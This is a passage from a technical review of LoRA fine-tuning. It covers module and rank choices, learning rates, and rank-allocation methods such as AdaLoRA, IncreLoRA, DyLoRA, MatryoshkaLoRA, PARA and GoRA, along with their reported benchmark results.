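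Adapting more matrices can also increase forgetting. *GAIN* (2026) measured how much worse GPT-2 Large predicted earlier text after LoRA training on a new domain. Perplexity rose by 11.7 percent with rank-8 adapters on the attention output matrix alone, and by 21.6 percent with adapters on all four attention matrices. Doubling the rank to 16 on the output matrix alone brought the increase to only 13.3 percent. A lower learning rate reduced the forgetting when all four matrices were adapted, but didn't remove the gap. These figures don't show whether the model also learned more of the new domain when all four were adapted.

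None of these comparisons used DPO. Chen and colleagues adapted only attention in their block-level DPO study, so they did not test whether MLP adapters would have done better.

### When rank matters

An adapter needs a higher rank when the training data contain more than it can absorb. In Schulman and colleagues' experiments, exceeding that capacity slowed learning, but the loss didn't level off at a fixed minimum. Performance can drop more abruptly when the task is exact recall. *Understanding LoRA as Knowledge Memory* (2026) tested how many facts an adapter could store and found that performance collapsed once they exceeded its capacity. MLP-only adapters also did better than attention-only ones in every setting of that study.

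Thinking Machines Lab's *lora primer* suggests, as a rough rule for SFT, that the adapter should have at least as many parameters as the dataset's answers have tokens. On Llama-3.1-8B, a rank-32 adapter on all seven matrices in every layer has 84 million parameters, which by this rule would be enough for up to 84 million answer tokens.

The programming results of Biderman and colleagues show how rough this rule is. Their dataset had 73 million tokens, including the questions. A rank-64 adapter on all of Llama-2-7B's layer matrices has about 160 million parameters, more than twice the number of tokens, yet it scored 8 points lower than rank 256 after four epochs. On mathematics, rank 64 came much closer to full fine-tuning, scoring 0.624 on GSM8K against 0.642, although that dataset was larger, at 103 million tokens. Biderman and colleagues suggest that English mathematics problems are closer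 to the pretraining data than code is. The required rank may therefore depend on both the amount of data and how unfamiliar it is.

Much lower ranks are sometimes enough. Baseten (2025), a model-hosting company, trained a model to write clinical notes, using 30,000 examples with about 1,000 output tokens each. Ranks of 8 and above matched full fine-tuning on this dataset, while rank 4 showed the first signs of falling behind.

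Continued pretraining is harder for LoRA. When Biderman and colleagues trained on 20 billion tokens of Python code, LoRA at rank 256 scored 0.224 on HumanEval and full fine-tuning scored 0.263. After training on mathematical web pages, the GSM8K scores were 0.203 for LoRA and 0.293 for full fine-tuning. They also found that explaining 90 percent of the variance in each weight change from full fine-tuning on code took 10 to 100 times as many directions as a typical LoRA rank, with more needed in MLP matrices than in attention matrices. AdaLoRA, a method that moves rank between matrices during training, also tends to assign more rank to the MLP. But the rank of an unrestricted update doesn't show how much rank a task requires, because a lower-rank solution may exist and nothing in full fine-tuning steers training towards it.

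Reinforcement learning may need little adapter capacity. Schulman and colleagues point out that DeepSeek-R1-Zero learned from about 5.3 million answers, which would supply about 5.3 million bits. Earlier research found that neural networks can store around two bits per parameter, and at that rate a rank-1 adapter on all of Llama-3.1-8B's layer matrices could store 5.2 million bits. Schulman and colleagues predict that a low-rank adapter could reproduce DeepSeek's result. The estimate applies to policy-gradient methods with one reward per answer, and other reinforcement-learning methods could extract more information from each attempt.

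### Choosing modules, learning rate and rank

The choice of modules should come before the choice of rank. Adapting all linear matrices in every layer, including those in each expert of a mixture-of-experts model, is a sensible default. If that adapter is too large, lowering the rank is usually better than leaving out the MLP. *A Note on LoRA* (2024), which draws on several years of using LoRA in commercial products, agrees that adapting all matrices usually works best. However, it recommends starting with attention, then adding the embedding and then the MLP until performance is good enough. Later evidence favours starting with the MLP.

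Wide adapters use some extra memory, but that is a weak reason to avoid them. In one example from Dettmers and colleagues, the adapter parameters for a 7-billion-parameter model took up 26 MB, compared with about 5,000 MB for the 4-bit model. In the PEFT test, moving the adapters to the MLP raised peak memory from 20.7 to 23.0 GB with almost the same number of parameters. Changing the MLP rank had a negligible effect on peak memory.

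Developers should also check that the adapters are where they expect. PEFT finds target modules by name and raises an error only if none of the names matches. Some Gemma 4 layers have no separate value projection, so the usual list of seven names gives those layers fewer adapters without an error. Developers can catch this by comparing the reported number of trainable parameters with a count calculated from the matrix shapes.

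**The learning rate comes next**, because a poor rate can hide the benefit of good modules or a higher rank. Across 14 Llama and Qwen models, Schulman and colleagues found that LoRA's best learning rate was about ten times that of full fine-tuning. They suggest around 15 times for runs of under about 100 steps. Thinking Machines Lab's *SL hyperparams* gives a formula for the starting value:

learning rate = 0.0005 × (2000/H)^P

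H is the width of the residual stream, and P is 0.781 for Llama and 0.0775 for Qwen. For a width of 4,096, the formula gives a learning rate of about 0.0003 for Llama and 0.0005 for Qwen. *A Note on LoRA* reports that narrow adapters need a higher learning rate, and the Qwen3-4B replication found the same for attention-only adapters.

The formula doesn't include rank, but the best learning rate depends somewhat on it. In the replication, the best rate doubled between rank 1 and rank 256. *Learning Rate Scaling across LoRA Ranks and Transfer to Full Finetuning* also describes the best rate as shifting with adapter size. A comparison of ranks therefore needs a separate learning rate search at each rank.

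Researchers still disagree about how to set α. Biderman and colleagues needed α to rise with the rank, while Schulman and colleagues kept it at 32 and found nothing better. Their learning-rate searches and datasets differed, so the results don't show which convention is better in general. The simplest approach is to choose one and use it in every run.

Tuning the learning rate may also be more worthwhile than switching to a newer form of LoRA. *Learning Rate Matters* compared ordinary LoRA with nine variants and found that, once each was thoroughly tuned, the best scores of all ten methods were within 1 to 2 percent of each other.

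**Rank comes last.** For SFT, a developer can start at rank 32 and repeat the run at rank 128. If the learning curves stay together, rank 32 is enough. If the rank-32 curve starts well but then falls behind, the adapter is probably running out of capacity, and a higher rank is worth trying. For reinforcement learning with one reward per answer, a rank between 1 and 32 is a reasonable starting point.

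A higher rank also adds computation. Schulman and colleagues calculate that LoRA at rank r on a square matrix of width N needs about 2/3 + 2r/N of the arithmetic of full fine-tuning. With N = 4,096, that is 67 percent at rank 16 and 79 percent at rank 256. Training may not be faster, however, since Biderman and colleagues found that standard LoRA software often ran more slowly than full fine-tuning at the same batch size.

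## AdaLoRA: moving rank between matrices during training

Uniform allocation gives every matrix the same rank, even if some need less. AdaLoRA, a method from 2023, starts with more rank than it will keep, scores every direction in every adapter during training and removes the lowest-scoring ones. Matrices whose directions score well end up with a higher rank. In its first tests, on small models, AdaLoRA scored about 0.7 to 1 point higher than LoRA with equal ranks. Some of that gain came from the form of the adapter rather than from moving rank, and later comparisons are less favourable.

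### The test behind the method

In *AdaLoRA*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2023) first tested whether an adapter's location matters when its size is fixed. They used DeBERTaV3-base, a 12-layer encoder with 183 million parameters. Encoders read a whole text at once, and developers mostly use them to classify text. Each DeBERTaV3-base layer has four attention matrices and only two MLP matrices, because its MLP has no gate. The task was MNLI, in which the model judges whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither.

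Every run had about 0.28 million trainable parameters. Some runs adapted a single type of matrix in all 12 layers. With this model's matrix shapes, that parameter count allows rank 15 for one type of attention matrix or rank 6 for one type of MLP matrix, and the MLP adapters did better despite their lower rank. Other runs adapted every matrix in a few layers, and adapting the top layers worked better than adapting the bottom ones.

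Zhang and colleagues concluded that important matrices should get more of the rank budget. The test supports this only indirectly, because it compares adapters used on their own. Once every matrix has some rank, an extra unit of rank in the MLP may add much less than the first few did.

### An update made of removable parts

AdaLoRA writes the update in a form that resembles a singular value decomposition:

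ΔW = PΛQ = λ₁p₁q₁ + λ₂p₂q₂ + … + λ_r p_r q_r

P has r columns, Q has r rows, and Λ is a diagonal matrix that holds the values λ. Each column p of P forms a triplet with its value λ and the matching row q of Q. P and Q start with random numbers and Λ with zeros, so the adapter initially has no effect. AdaLoRA keeps LoRA's scaling factor, α/r.

In a true decomposition, the columns of P are perpendicular to each other and have length 1, and so do the rows of Q. Computing one for every matrix at every pruning step would be very slow, so AdaLoRA adds a penalty to the training loss instead:

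R(P, Q) = ‖PᵀP − I‖² + ‖QQᵀ − I‖²

Zhang and colleagues multiplied this penalty by a coefficient γ between 0.1 and 0.5. In a run with γ at 0.1, both terms of the penalty fell to about 0.001 early in training. The values λ can still be negative, unlike true singular values.

The penalty makes the effect of pruning predictable. If the directions are perpendicular unit vectors, removing a triplet changes the update by exactly |λ| in Frobenius norm. In ordinary LoRA, two large terms can nearly cancel, so deleting one would change the update a lot.

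AdaLoRA removes a triplet by setting λ to zero and leaving p and q in place, which makes the removal reversible. If G is the gradient of the loss with respect to ΔW, the gradient for λ is

∂L/∂λ = pᵀGqᵀ

The gradient for λ doesn't depend on the value of λ, so the next training step can move λ away from zero again. In LoRA, deleting part of an adapter means zeroing a column b of B and the matching row a of A. The gradient for b is Gaᵀ and the gradient for a is bᵀG. Both are zero when a and b are zero, so training can't move either one away from zero.

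### Scoring a triplet

For a single trainable number w, the product of w and its gradient approximates how much the loss would change if w became zero. Zhang and colleagues take the size of that product as the sensitivity:

I(w) = |w · ∂L/∂w|

Each mini-batch gives a different gradient, so AdaLoRA keeps two running averages. One tracks the sensitivity, and the other tracks how far the sensitivity strays from its average:

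Ī_t = β₁Ī_(t−1) + (1 − β₁)I_t

Ū_t = β₂Ū_(t−1) + (1 − β₂)|I_t − Ī_t|

With both β values at their default of 0.85, a mini-batch's influence halves in about four steps. Each number's score is the product of the two averages, s(w) = Ī · Ū, a formula taken from PLATON, an earlier pruning method. Multiplying by Ū raises the score of numbers whose sensitivity fluctuates, so AdaLoRA is slower to discard a number when its importance is uncertain.

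The score of a triplet adds up its three parts:

S = s(λ) + (average of s over p) + (average of s over q)

Taking averages over p and q stops large matrices from scoring higher simply because their vectors are longer.

A triplet whose λ is zero has almost no sensitivity, because the task gradients for p and q both contain λ as a factor. Its score falls unless λ grows again before the next pruning. On large datasets, AdaLoRA therefore prunes only every 100 steps, which leaves time for a pruned triplet's λ to grow back.

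### The budget and a worked example

The budget b is the total number of nonzero λ values in the whole model. One training step works as follows:

1. Compute the loss on a mini-batch, including the penalty, and its gradients.
2. Compute the sensitivity of every entry of P, Λ and Q, and update the running averages.
3. Combine these into one score per triplet.
4. Update P, Λ and Q with the optimizer.
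5. At a pruning step, rank the triplets of all matrices together, keep λ for the top b and set the rest to zero.

The budget usually starts at 1.5 times its target, b_T. It stays at this initial value, b₀, for t_i warm-up steps, then falls along a cubic curve:

b(t) = b_T + (b₀ − b_T) × (1 − (t − t_i)/(T − t_i − t_f))³

T is the total number of steps. For the last t_f steps, the allocation stays fixed and only the surviving triplets contribute. This version of the formula is from *A Unified Study of LoRA Variants* (He, Ye and colleagues, 2026). The version in *AdaLoRA* also subtracts t_f in the numerator, so it neither starts at b₀ nor ends at b_T.

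As an example, suppose two adapted matrices, X and Y, have three triplets each, and the budget falls from six to four in a run of 1,000 steps. Warm-up lasts 100 steps, the fixed phase lasts 500, and AdaLoRA prunes every 100 steps. At step 200, the formula gives 4 + 2 × 0.75³ = 4.84, which rounds to five. At step 300, it gives 4 + 2 × 0.5³ = 4.25, which rounds to four. With invented scores, pruning could go like this:

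| Triplet | Score at step 200 | Top five | Score at step 300 | Top four |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X1 | 0.90 | Keep | 0.95 | Keep |
| X2 | 0.60 | Keep | 0.65 | Keep |
| X3 | 0.10 | Set λ to zero | 0.40 | Keep |
| Y1 | 0.70 | Keep | 0.60 | Keep |
| Y2 | 0.30 | Keep | 0.25 | Set λ to zero |
| Y3 | 0.20 | Keep | 0.15 | Set λ to zero |

X3 drops out at step 200, but its λ grows again over the next 100 steps and its score recovers. If the order then stays the same, X finishes with rank 3 and Y with rank 1, whereas uniform allocation would have given both rank 2. X could not have reached rank 4, even if that would have been useful, because it started with only three triplets.

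DeBERTaV3-base has 72 adapted matrices, six in each of 12 layers, so final budgets of 144, 288 and 576 mean average ranks of 2, 4 and 8. The initial ranks were 4, 6 and 12, which is twice the final average for the smallest of these budgets and 1.5 times for the other two.

The other settings varied widely between datasets. The approximate totals below follow from the dataset sizes, a batch size of 32 and the number of epochs:

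| Dataset | Total steps | Warm-up | Steps between prunings | Fixed phase | γ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 86,000 | 8,000 | 100 | 50,000 | 0.1 |
| SST-2 | 50,000 | 6,000 | 100 | 22,000 | 0.1 |
| CoLA | 6,600 | 800 | 10 | 3,500 | 0.5 |
| RTE | 3,900 | 600 | 1 | 1,800 | 0.3 |

The fixed phase took roughly half of each run. A developer with a new dataset has to choose all these values as well as the learning rate.

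### Results in 2023

GLUE is a collection of short language-understanding tasks, including the four in the table above. Zhang and colleagues compared AdaLoRA with LoRA on all the same matrices and averaged five seeds:

| Method | Trainable parameters | GLUE average |
|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning | 184 million | 88.09 |
| LoRA, rank 8 | 1.33 million | 88.34 |
| AdaLoRA, average rank 8 | 1.27 million | 89.31 |
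| LoRA, rank 2 | 0.33 million | 88.15 |
| AdaLoRA, average rank 2 | 0.32 million | 88.86 |

The gains varied by task. At the larger budget, AdaLoRA was ahead by 2.9 points on RTE but only 0.1 on MNLI. RTE accounts for more than a third of the average gain, although its development set has only 276 examples.

AdaLoRA also outscored LoRA on tasks other than classification. On SQuAD 2.0, a question-answering test, it scored 88.7 against LoRA's 87.5 at the smallest budget. Zhang and colleagues also trained BART-large, an encoder-decoder model, to summarize news articles from the XSum dataset. With adapters 1.1 percent of the model's size, AdaLoRA scored 21.13 on ROUGE-2, which counts word pairs shared with a reference summary. LoRA scored 20.20 and full fine-tuning scored 22.33.

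An ablation on SST-2, which asks whether a film review is positive, separates the effect of the adapter's new form from the effect of moving rank. At average rank 8, ordinary LoRA scored 94.95 percent, the PΛQ form with equal ranks scored 95.53, and full AdaLoRA scored 96.10. Half of the gain came without moving any rank, and the other half is a difference of five sentences out of the 872 in the development set. On MNLI, the three scores were 90.57, 90.62 and 90.77, in the same order. Dropping the orthogonality penalty from AdaLoRA lowered its SST-2 score to 95.10.

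Another ablation at the same budget changed the way of pruning:

| Method | SST-2 | RTE | CoLA |
|---|---|---|---|
| LoRA, equal rank | 94.95 | 85.20 | 69.82 |
| LoRA with pruned rows and columns | 94.95 | 87.00 | 69.57 |
| AdaLoRA, scored by size of λ | 95.87 | 88.00 | 70.38 |
| AdaLoRA, scored by sensitivity alone | 95.64 | 88.10 | 70.19 |
| AdaLoRA, full score | 96.10 | 88.09 | 71.45 |

The full score clearly helped on CoLA, which tests whether a model can judge if sentences are grammatical. On RTE, the results for all three scores were within 0.1 point of each other. Just keeping the largest values of λ gave most of the improvement over equal-rank LoRA.

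### Later comparisons and costs

*A Bayesian Interpretation of Adaptive Low-Rank Adaptation* (Chen and Garner, 2024) repeated the GLUE comparison with the same model. AdaLoRA led by 0.44 points at average rank 2 and by 0.50 at average rank 4. Zhang and colleagues had reported a larger lead of 0.71 points at average rank 2.

He and colleagues tested seven learning rates on RoBERTa-base, another small encoder, using one seed. LoRA's best GLUE average was 79.66, at a rate of 0.0001. AdaLoRA's was 79.75, at a rate ten times as high. AdaLoRA scored only 72.46 at LoRA's best rate, and LoRA scored only 43.60 at AdaLoRA's best rate because training failed on several tasks. Comparing the two methods at the same rate could therefore favour either one by a wide margin.

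Even with this sweep, which method scores higher depends on how the learning rates are chosen. The averages above include WNLI, a very small task with erratic scores, which Zhang and colleagues left out. Without WNLI, AdaLoRA's lead at the same two rates grows to 1.0 point. But if a separate rate is chosen for each task, as Zhang and colleagues did, He and colleagues' published scores without WNLI average 85.1 for LoRA and 84.7 for AdaLoRA.

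Reports also differ greatly on how much training time AdaLoRA adds. Zhang and colleagues measured about 11 percent more time per epoch on MNLI, with almost no extra memory. On Llama-3.1-8B, He and colleagues needed 12 hours and 10 minutes for AdaLoRA and 4 hours and 42 minutes for LoRA, again with similar memory. Their batch size of 1 may exaggerate the difference, because scoring takes the same time per step however many examples the batch contains.

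The original experiments tested small models, mostly on classification, and included no instruction tuning or preference training, so their results may not carry over to other kinds of post-training. For example, *When Gradient Importance Lies* reports that allocating rank by gradient size failed under GRPO.

### Where the rank went

Zhang and colleagues report that AdaLoRA gave more rank to MLP matrices and to the top layers, in a similar pattern across budgets, tasks and models. The pattern matches the result of their motivating test, which they take as evidence that the score identifies the important matrices.

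The published parameter counts suggest a more complicated pattern, with fewer triplets in the MLP than an even spread would put there. In DeBERTaV3-base, a triplet has 3,841 parameters in an MLP matrix and 1,537 in an attention matrix. Spreading 576 triplets evenly would put a third of them in the MLP and give 1.33 million parameters. The published figure for AdaLoRA with 576 triplets is 1.27 million. If that figure counts the surviving triplets, only about 29 percent of them were in the MLP.

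A rank map in *IncreLoRA*, by another team (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2023), may explain this. It shows that AdaLoRA, when run on SST-2, favoured the value, attention output and first MLP matrices, but not the second MLP matrix. "More rank for the MLP" may therefore describe only one of the MLP's two matrices.

The learned rank map depends on the optimizer as well as on the model and the task. Chen and Garner trained on MNLI with Adam and with IVON, an optimizer that also estimates how uncertain each weight is. With the same sensitivity score, the two optimizers produced visibly different rank maps, each averaged over five seeds.

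### IncreLoRA and the rank ceiling

An adapter can't end with more rank than it started with, so with an average rank of 8 and an initial rank of 12, no matrix can exceed 12. Raising that limit means giving every matrix a higher initial rank, which takes more compute early in training.

*IncreLoRA* reverses the process. Every adapter starts at rank 1, and at regular intervals the h highest-scoring matrices each gain a triplet until the total reaches the budget. Suppose six of DeBERTa's 72 matrices gain a triplet in each round, and the final budget is 144. The 72 additions then take 12 rounds, so one matrix could reach rank 13, compared with a maximum of 4 in AdaLoRA at the same budget.

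Triplets added late in training are trained for fewer steps. IncreLoRA therefore trains each new pair of vectors before it is needed, with λ fixed at 0.00001 so that the pair barely affects the model, and restarts the learning-rate warm-up when the triplet becomes active. The method scored 88.81 percent on RTE with both measures and an orthogonality penalty, and 85.92 percent without all three.

IncreLoRA averaged 89.51 on GLUE against AdaLoRA's 89.03 with about 0.3 million parameters, and 89.61 against 89.46 with about 1.3 million, using IncreLoRA's own averaging method. The AdaLoRA scores came from the original paper, not new runs. IncreLoRA also had slightly more parameters, because both methods set their budgets by rank and each triplet adds more parameters in the MLP than in attention.

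The same paper tested whether the final ranks are useful by themselves. It gave new adapters the ranks that each method had found, then trained them from the start without moving any rank:

| Training | SST-2 | CoLA |
|---|---|---|
| AdaLoRA | 95.86 | 70.64 |
| Fixed ranks from AdaLoRA | 95.76 | 70.31 |
| IncreLoRA | 96.22 | 71.48 |
| Fixed ranks from IncreLoRA | 95.87 | 70.66 |

Both sets of fixed ranks did slightly worse than the method that produced them, so changing rank during training may itself help. But the difference for AdaLoRA on SST-2 amounts to less than one sentence in the evaluation set. The experiment also has no equal-rank adapter in the same PΛQ form, so it can't measure how much the learned ranks helped.

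### What the score measures

Chen and Garner give AdaLoRA's sensitivity a statistical interpretation. They treat each weight as a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ. The signal-to-noise ratio, |μ|/σ, is high when the weight is clearly different from zero. In IVON, 1/σ rises with the typical size of the weight's gradient, so, leaving out a constant and a weight-decay term,

|μ|/σ ≈ |w| × √(average squared gradient)

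This closely resembles AdaLoRA's sensitivity score, |w · ∂L/∂w|. On this reading, the score works because it favours weights that are both large and well determined by the data.

They then used different scores to allocate an average rank of 2:

| Method | Optimizer | GLUE average |
|---|---|---|
| LoRA, equal rank | Adam | 88.54 |
| AdaLoRA, sensitivity | Adam | 88.98 |
| AdaLoRA, sensitivity | IVON | 88.97 |
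| AdaLoRA, signal-to-noise ratio | IVON | 89.23 |
| AdaLoRA, weight size alone | IVON | 89.18 |
| AdaLoRA, 1/σ alone | IVON | 88.95 |

Weight size alone did about as well as the full ratio, and Chen and Garner conclude that it is the main indicator of importance. Scoring by 1/σ (last row) spread the rank almost evenly over the matrices, yet gave nearly the same result as AdaLoRA's usual score. Much of the advantage over LoRA may therefore come from the adapter's form or its training rather than from uneven allocation. The comparison doesn't include an equal-rank adapter trained with IVON, which would test this.

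AdaLoRA's uncertainty factor is harder to justify on this reading, because it gives higher scores to weights whose sensitivity fluctuates more. This protects weights whose importance is still unclear. *IGU-LoRA* (Cui, Li and colleagues, 2026) divides by the uncertainty instead of multiplying by it, which favors weights whose importance is already well established. For example, if two weights have an average sensitivity of 0.10 but typically deviate from it by 0.02 and 0.05, AdaLoRA scores them 0.002 and 0.005. Division gives 5 and 2, which reverses their order.

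Cui and colleagues also object that sensitivity measures only the local slope of the loss. If the loss is flat around the current weights, a weight can score near zero even though removing it completely would do damage. AdaLoRA's running averages smooth out noise between batches, but they still average local slopes. IGU-LoRA therefore averages the gradient along a path from no update to the current one:

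s(w) = |w × (average of ∂L/∂w at αΔW, for α from 0 to 1)|

To save time, it samples one random point on the path for each mini-batch, in addition to the two ends.

Other critics focus on interactions. *FT-MDT* (2025) points out that sensitivity estimates the effect of changing one parameter while the others stay fixed. But AdaLoRA removes many triplets at once, so, like ILA, it can undervalue parts that could replace each other. *ShapLoRA* (2026) argues that existing scores don't reliably reflect each rank's contribution, and proposes a score based on Shapley values, which divide credit among cooperating parts.

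### Learned rank and the size of a full fine-tuning delta

A high learned rank means that many of a matrix's triplets scored well against those of other matrices. It doesn't mean that full fine-tuning would change that matrix the most. Rank counts directions, while the Frobenius norm depends on how large the change is along each of them:

‖ΔW‖² = σ₁² + σ₂² + σ₃² + …

Suppose full fine-tuning gives one matrix a delta with singular values 10, 1 and 1, and another matrix a delta with ten singular values of 2. The first delta is larger, with a squared norm of 102 against 40. But a rank-1 adapter could capture 98 percent of the first delta's squared norm and only 10 percent of the second's, so the matrix that changed less would need more rank. These percentages follow from a classical theorem, reviewed by Balzano and colleagues, that the best rank-r approximation keeps the r largest singular values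 and loses the squares of the rest.

The number of directions a layer needs is also different from how much the layer matters for the task. *LoRA-GA$^2$* (2026), a later allocation method, scores the two separately. Sensitivity measures how much a layer matters for the loss, and effective rank measures how many independent directions its gradient needs. A layer with high sensitivity and low effective rank should get enough rank for its main direction and little more. AdaLoRA mixes these two quantities, because a matrix gains rank only if several of its triplets score well.

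The budget also affects the final ranks. A matrix can end at rank 0 because other matrices had higher-scoring triplets, even if full fine-tuning would have changed it usefully. Another can stop at the maximum rank when a higher one would have helped.

AdaLoRA tends to assign more rank to top layers, which resembles the larger weight changes that researchers have measured in late layers after SFT, but those measurements come from other models and tasks. A direct comparison would run full fine-tuning and AdaLoRA with a high initial rank from the same checkpoint, on the same data and with several seeds. It could then test whether each matrix's learned rank correlates with the norm of its full fine-tuning delta, the number of directions needed to reproduce most of that delta, or neither.

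## DyLoRA, rank set before training, and tests against equal rank

AdaLoRA sets the rank of each matrix during training. Other methods set it beforehand, using a few batches of data, or afterwards, by inspecting the finished adapter. Uneven rank gives a modest gain when a developer compresses a finished adapter. When a method sets the ranks before training, the gain over equal rank is no larger than the variation between seeds, and in the one study that used GRPO, uneven rank performed worse than equal rank.

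### DyLoRA: one adapter for many ranks

An ordinary LoRA adapter works well only at its training rank. Its directions are in no particular order, so cutting a rank-8 adapter to rank 4 may remove something essential, and a developer who wants to compare ranks 1 to 8 has to train eight adapters. Valipour, Rezagholizadeh and colleagues (2022), in *DyLoRA*, trained a single adapter that works at every rank up to a chosen maximum. With a maximum of 8, each training step goes as follows:

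1. Draw a rank b at random from 1 to 8.
2. In every adapter, keep the first b rows of A and the first b columns of B, and ignore the rest.
3. Run the batch with this smaller adapter, scaled by α/b, and compute the loss.
4. Update only the rows and columns that took part.

If all ranks from one to eight are equally likely, the first direction takes part in every training step, the fifth in half of them and the eighth in an eighth of them. The first direction therefore has to be useful alone, and each later one learns to add to those before it. After training, the developer cuts the adapter to whatever rank suits the device. The idea comes from nested dropout, a 2014 method that trains a network to put its most important features first.

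DyLoRA avoids a search over ranks, but it uses the same rank b for every matrix, both in training and in use, so it doesn't determine which layers need a higher rank.

Valipour and colleagues tested it on RoBERTa-base with eight GLUE tasks and five seeds:

| Adapter | Used at rank 1 | Used at rank 4 | Used at rank 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| LoRA, trained at rank 8 | 54.90 | 80.00 | 85.27 |
| DyLoRA, maximum rank 8 | 84.22 | 85.53 | 85.44 |

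The low LoRA scores come from cutting down a rank-8 adapter, which nobody would do in practice. A LoRA adapter trained at rank 1 from the start averaged 92.09 on four of the tasks, slightly more than DyLoRA's 91.77 at the same rank. DyLoRA's main advantage is that it takes less time than training a separate LoRA adapter at each rank. On MRPC, a paraphrase detection task, one DyLoRA run took 408 seconds and one LoRA run took 400, so training LoRA at all eight ranks would take about 3,200 seconds.

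Training once instead of searching over ranks can reduce accuracy. On SST-2, the best score from a search over seven LoRA ranks up to 64 was 95.3 percent, while a single run of a DyLoRA variant that updates only row and column b at each step reached 94.38. On MRPC, the variant scored slightly higher than the search, 89.95 to 89.71.

Valipour and colleagues also tried computing the loss at all eight ranks in every step. The average score on CoLA rose from 52.64 to 54.12, but training took 1,176 seconds instead of 646. They kept the random draw because it was faster.

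### MatryoshkaLoRA

Modoranu, Safaryan and Alistarh (2026), in *MATRYOSHKALORA*, object that DyLoRA wastes data. When b is 2, directions 3 to 8 learn nothing from that batch. Their method adds several truncated adapters together in one forward pass:

ΔW = s₁B₁A₁ + s₂B₂A₂ + s₄B₄A₄ + s₈B₈A₈

Here A_k is the first k rows of A, B_k is the first k columns of B, and s_k is a scale. The first direction appears in all four terms and the eighth only in the last. If every scale is 1, the sum equals one ordinary adapter whose eight directions have the fixed weights 4, 3, 2, 2, 1, 1, 1 and 1. Training can apply these weights instead of computing each term separately, so it takes about as much compute as LoRA. After training, the developer drops the weights and cuts the adapter to the chosen rank.

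The main results are averages over three seeds. Each score is the mean accuracy over all ranks up to the maximum, which was 32 for the smaller model and 256 for the larger one. The mean weights each interval of ranks by its width, so ranks 128 to 256 make up half of the larger model's score.

| Model and test | Before training | LoRA | DyLoRA | MatryoshkaLoRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B, GSM8K, 8 worked examples | 34.7 | 34.5 | 34.9 | 38.4 |
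| Llama-3.1-8B, GSM8K, 3 worked examples | 74.0 | 74.3 | 74.4 | 77.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, GSM8K, 8 worked examples | 77.8 | 79.1 | 79.2 | 79.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, HellaSwag | 59.3 | 59.2 | 59.2 | 61.4 |

LoRA and DyLoRA barely improved on the untrained models in three of the four rows, which suggests they learned little. Modoranu and colleagues searched over learning rates for all three methods, but only up to 0.00008 for the 1B model and 0.00005 for the 8B one. They give LoRA's default scale as 1/R, where R is the maximum rank, and used a scale of 1 for MatryoshkaLoRA. If the baselines kept the default, the same A and B would change the weights only 1/32 or 1/256 as much as with a scale of 1, and those learning rates were probably too low to make up for it. In their ablation, MatryoshkaLoRA with a scale of 1/k needed a learning rate of 0.0009, nine times its best rate with a scale of 1, which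 supports this explanation.

The method also weights directions differently in training and in use. At a maximum rank of 256, the first direction has a weight of 9 during training and 1 afterwards, so training never computes the loss on the adapter that the developer deploys. A run that kept the weights at full rank would show how much dropping them reduces performance.

Like DyLoRA, MatryoshkaLoRA orders the directions within each matrix. Comparing directions from different matrices requires a common scale. Every evaluation used the same rank throughout the network.

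### Ranks chosen after training

The singular values of a finished update can serve as that scale. Kumaravelu, Gupta and Srijith (2026), in *Post-Optimization Adaptive Rank Allocation for LoRA*, trained ordinary LoRA at rank 16 everywhere and reduced the ranks afterwards. Their method, PARA, decomposes each update BA, pools the singular values of all matrices and keeps the largest ones, which for an average rank of 4 means the top quarter. One matrix may keep all 16 directions while another loses its adapter. PARA needs no data or gradients, and it takes little compute because the decomposition reduces to a 16 × 16 matrix for each adapter.

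For a given number of directions, PARA's rule keeps as much of the total weight change as possible, but it selects them by size alone. Kumaravelu and colleagues compared it with a rule based on Fisher information, and the two gave about the same accuracy.

In their most informative comparison, they cut the same rank-16 adapter either to rank 4 in every matrix or to an average rank of 4 across matrices. Both versions come from one training run, so the learning rate can't give either an advantage.

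| Task | LoRA trained at rank 4 | Rank 16 cut to 4 everywhere | Rank 16 cut to an average of 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 (images) | 68.11 | 78.23 | 79.08 |
| Stanford Cars (images) | 78.55 | 83.82 | 84.58 |
| QNLI | 88.14 | 86.85 | 88.71 |
| MRPC | 86.27 | 83.17 | 86.76 |
| CoLA | 82.17 | 81.64 | 82.26 |
| SST-2 | 92.89 | 92.22 | 93.46 |

The uneven cut did better than the equal cut on all of these tasks and on two more image datasets. But on images, most of the gain over rank-4 LoRA came from training at a higher rank. On the language tasks, the equal cut lost accuracy and the uneven cut recovered it, but ended only 0.1 to 0.6 points above LoRA trained at rank 4.

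The comparison doesn't report the spread across seeds. Its budget counts directions, not parameters, so the uneven adapter has more parameters if most of its directions are in MLP matrices. The test shows how many directions a finished update needs in each matrix, which may differ from the capacity each matrix needed during training.

### Ranks chosen before training

Setting ranks in advance avoids both AdaLoRA's pruning schedule and the cost of training a large adapter first. He, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *GoRA*, used gradients from a small sample of the training data:

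1. Run several batches through the pretrained model and average the gradient G of each matrix, without updating anything.
2. Multiply each weight by its gradient, and average the sizes of these products over the matrix to get its score.
3. Divide each score by the sum of all scores to get the matrix's share.
4. Convert the share into a rank, and apply a lower and an upper limit.
5. Choose the starting values of B so that the adapter begins close to one step of gradient descent.

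The conversion in step 4 is

r_i = share_i × T / √(d_in + d_out)

where T is the total budget. It equals the intended average rank multiplied by the sum of √(d_in + d_out) over all adapted matrices.

As an example, take the four attention matrices of one Llama-3.1-8B layer, an average rank of 8 and limits of 4 and 32. The budget T is then about 2,593. With invented shares, the ranks are:

| Matrix | Share | √(d_in + d_out) | Rank before rounding | Final rank |
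|---|---|---|---|---|
| Query | 10% | 90.5 | 2.9 | 4 |
| Key | 20% | 71.6 | 7.2 | 7 |
| Value | 45% | 71.6 | 16.3 | 16 |
| Attention output | 25% | 90.5 | 7.2 | 7 |

These adapters have 207,872 parameters, compared with 212,992 at rank 8 everywhere. The totals differ because each unit of rank adds d_in + d_out parameters, while the formula uses only the square root of that sum. Rounding and the limits add to the difference, which He and colleagues aimed to keep below 10 percent.

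The score applies AdaLoRA's sensitivity measure to the pretrained weights, so it estimates the effect of removing those weights rather than how much they need to change. Scoring by the gradient alone gave 72.70 percent on GSM8K, compared with 72.88 percent for the usual score. The difference was larger on HumanEval, a much smaller test, where the gradient alone gave 43.09 and the usual score gave 48.98.

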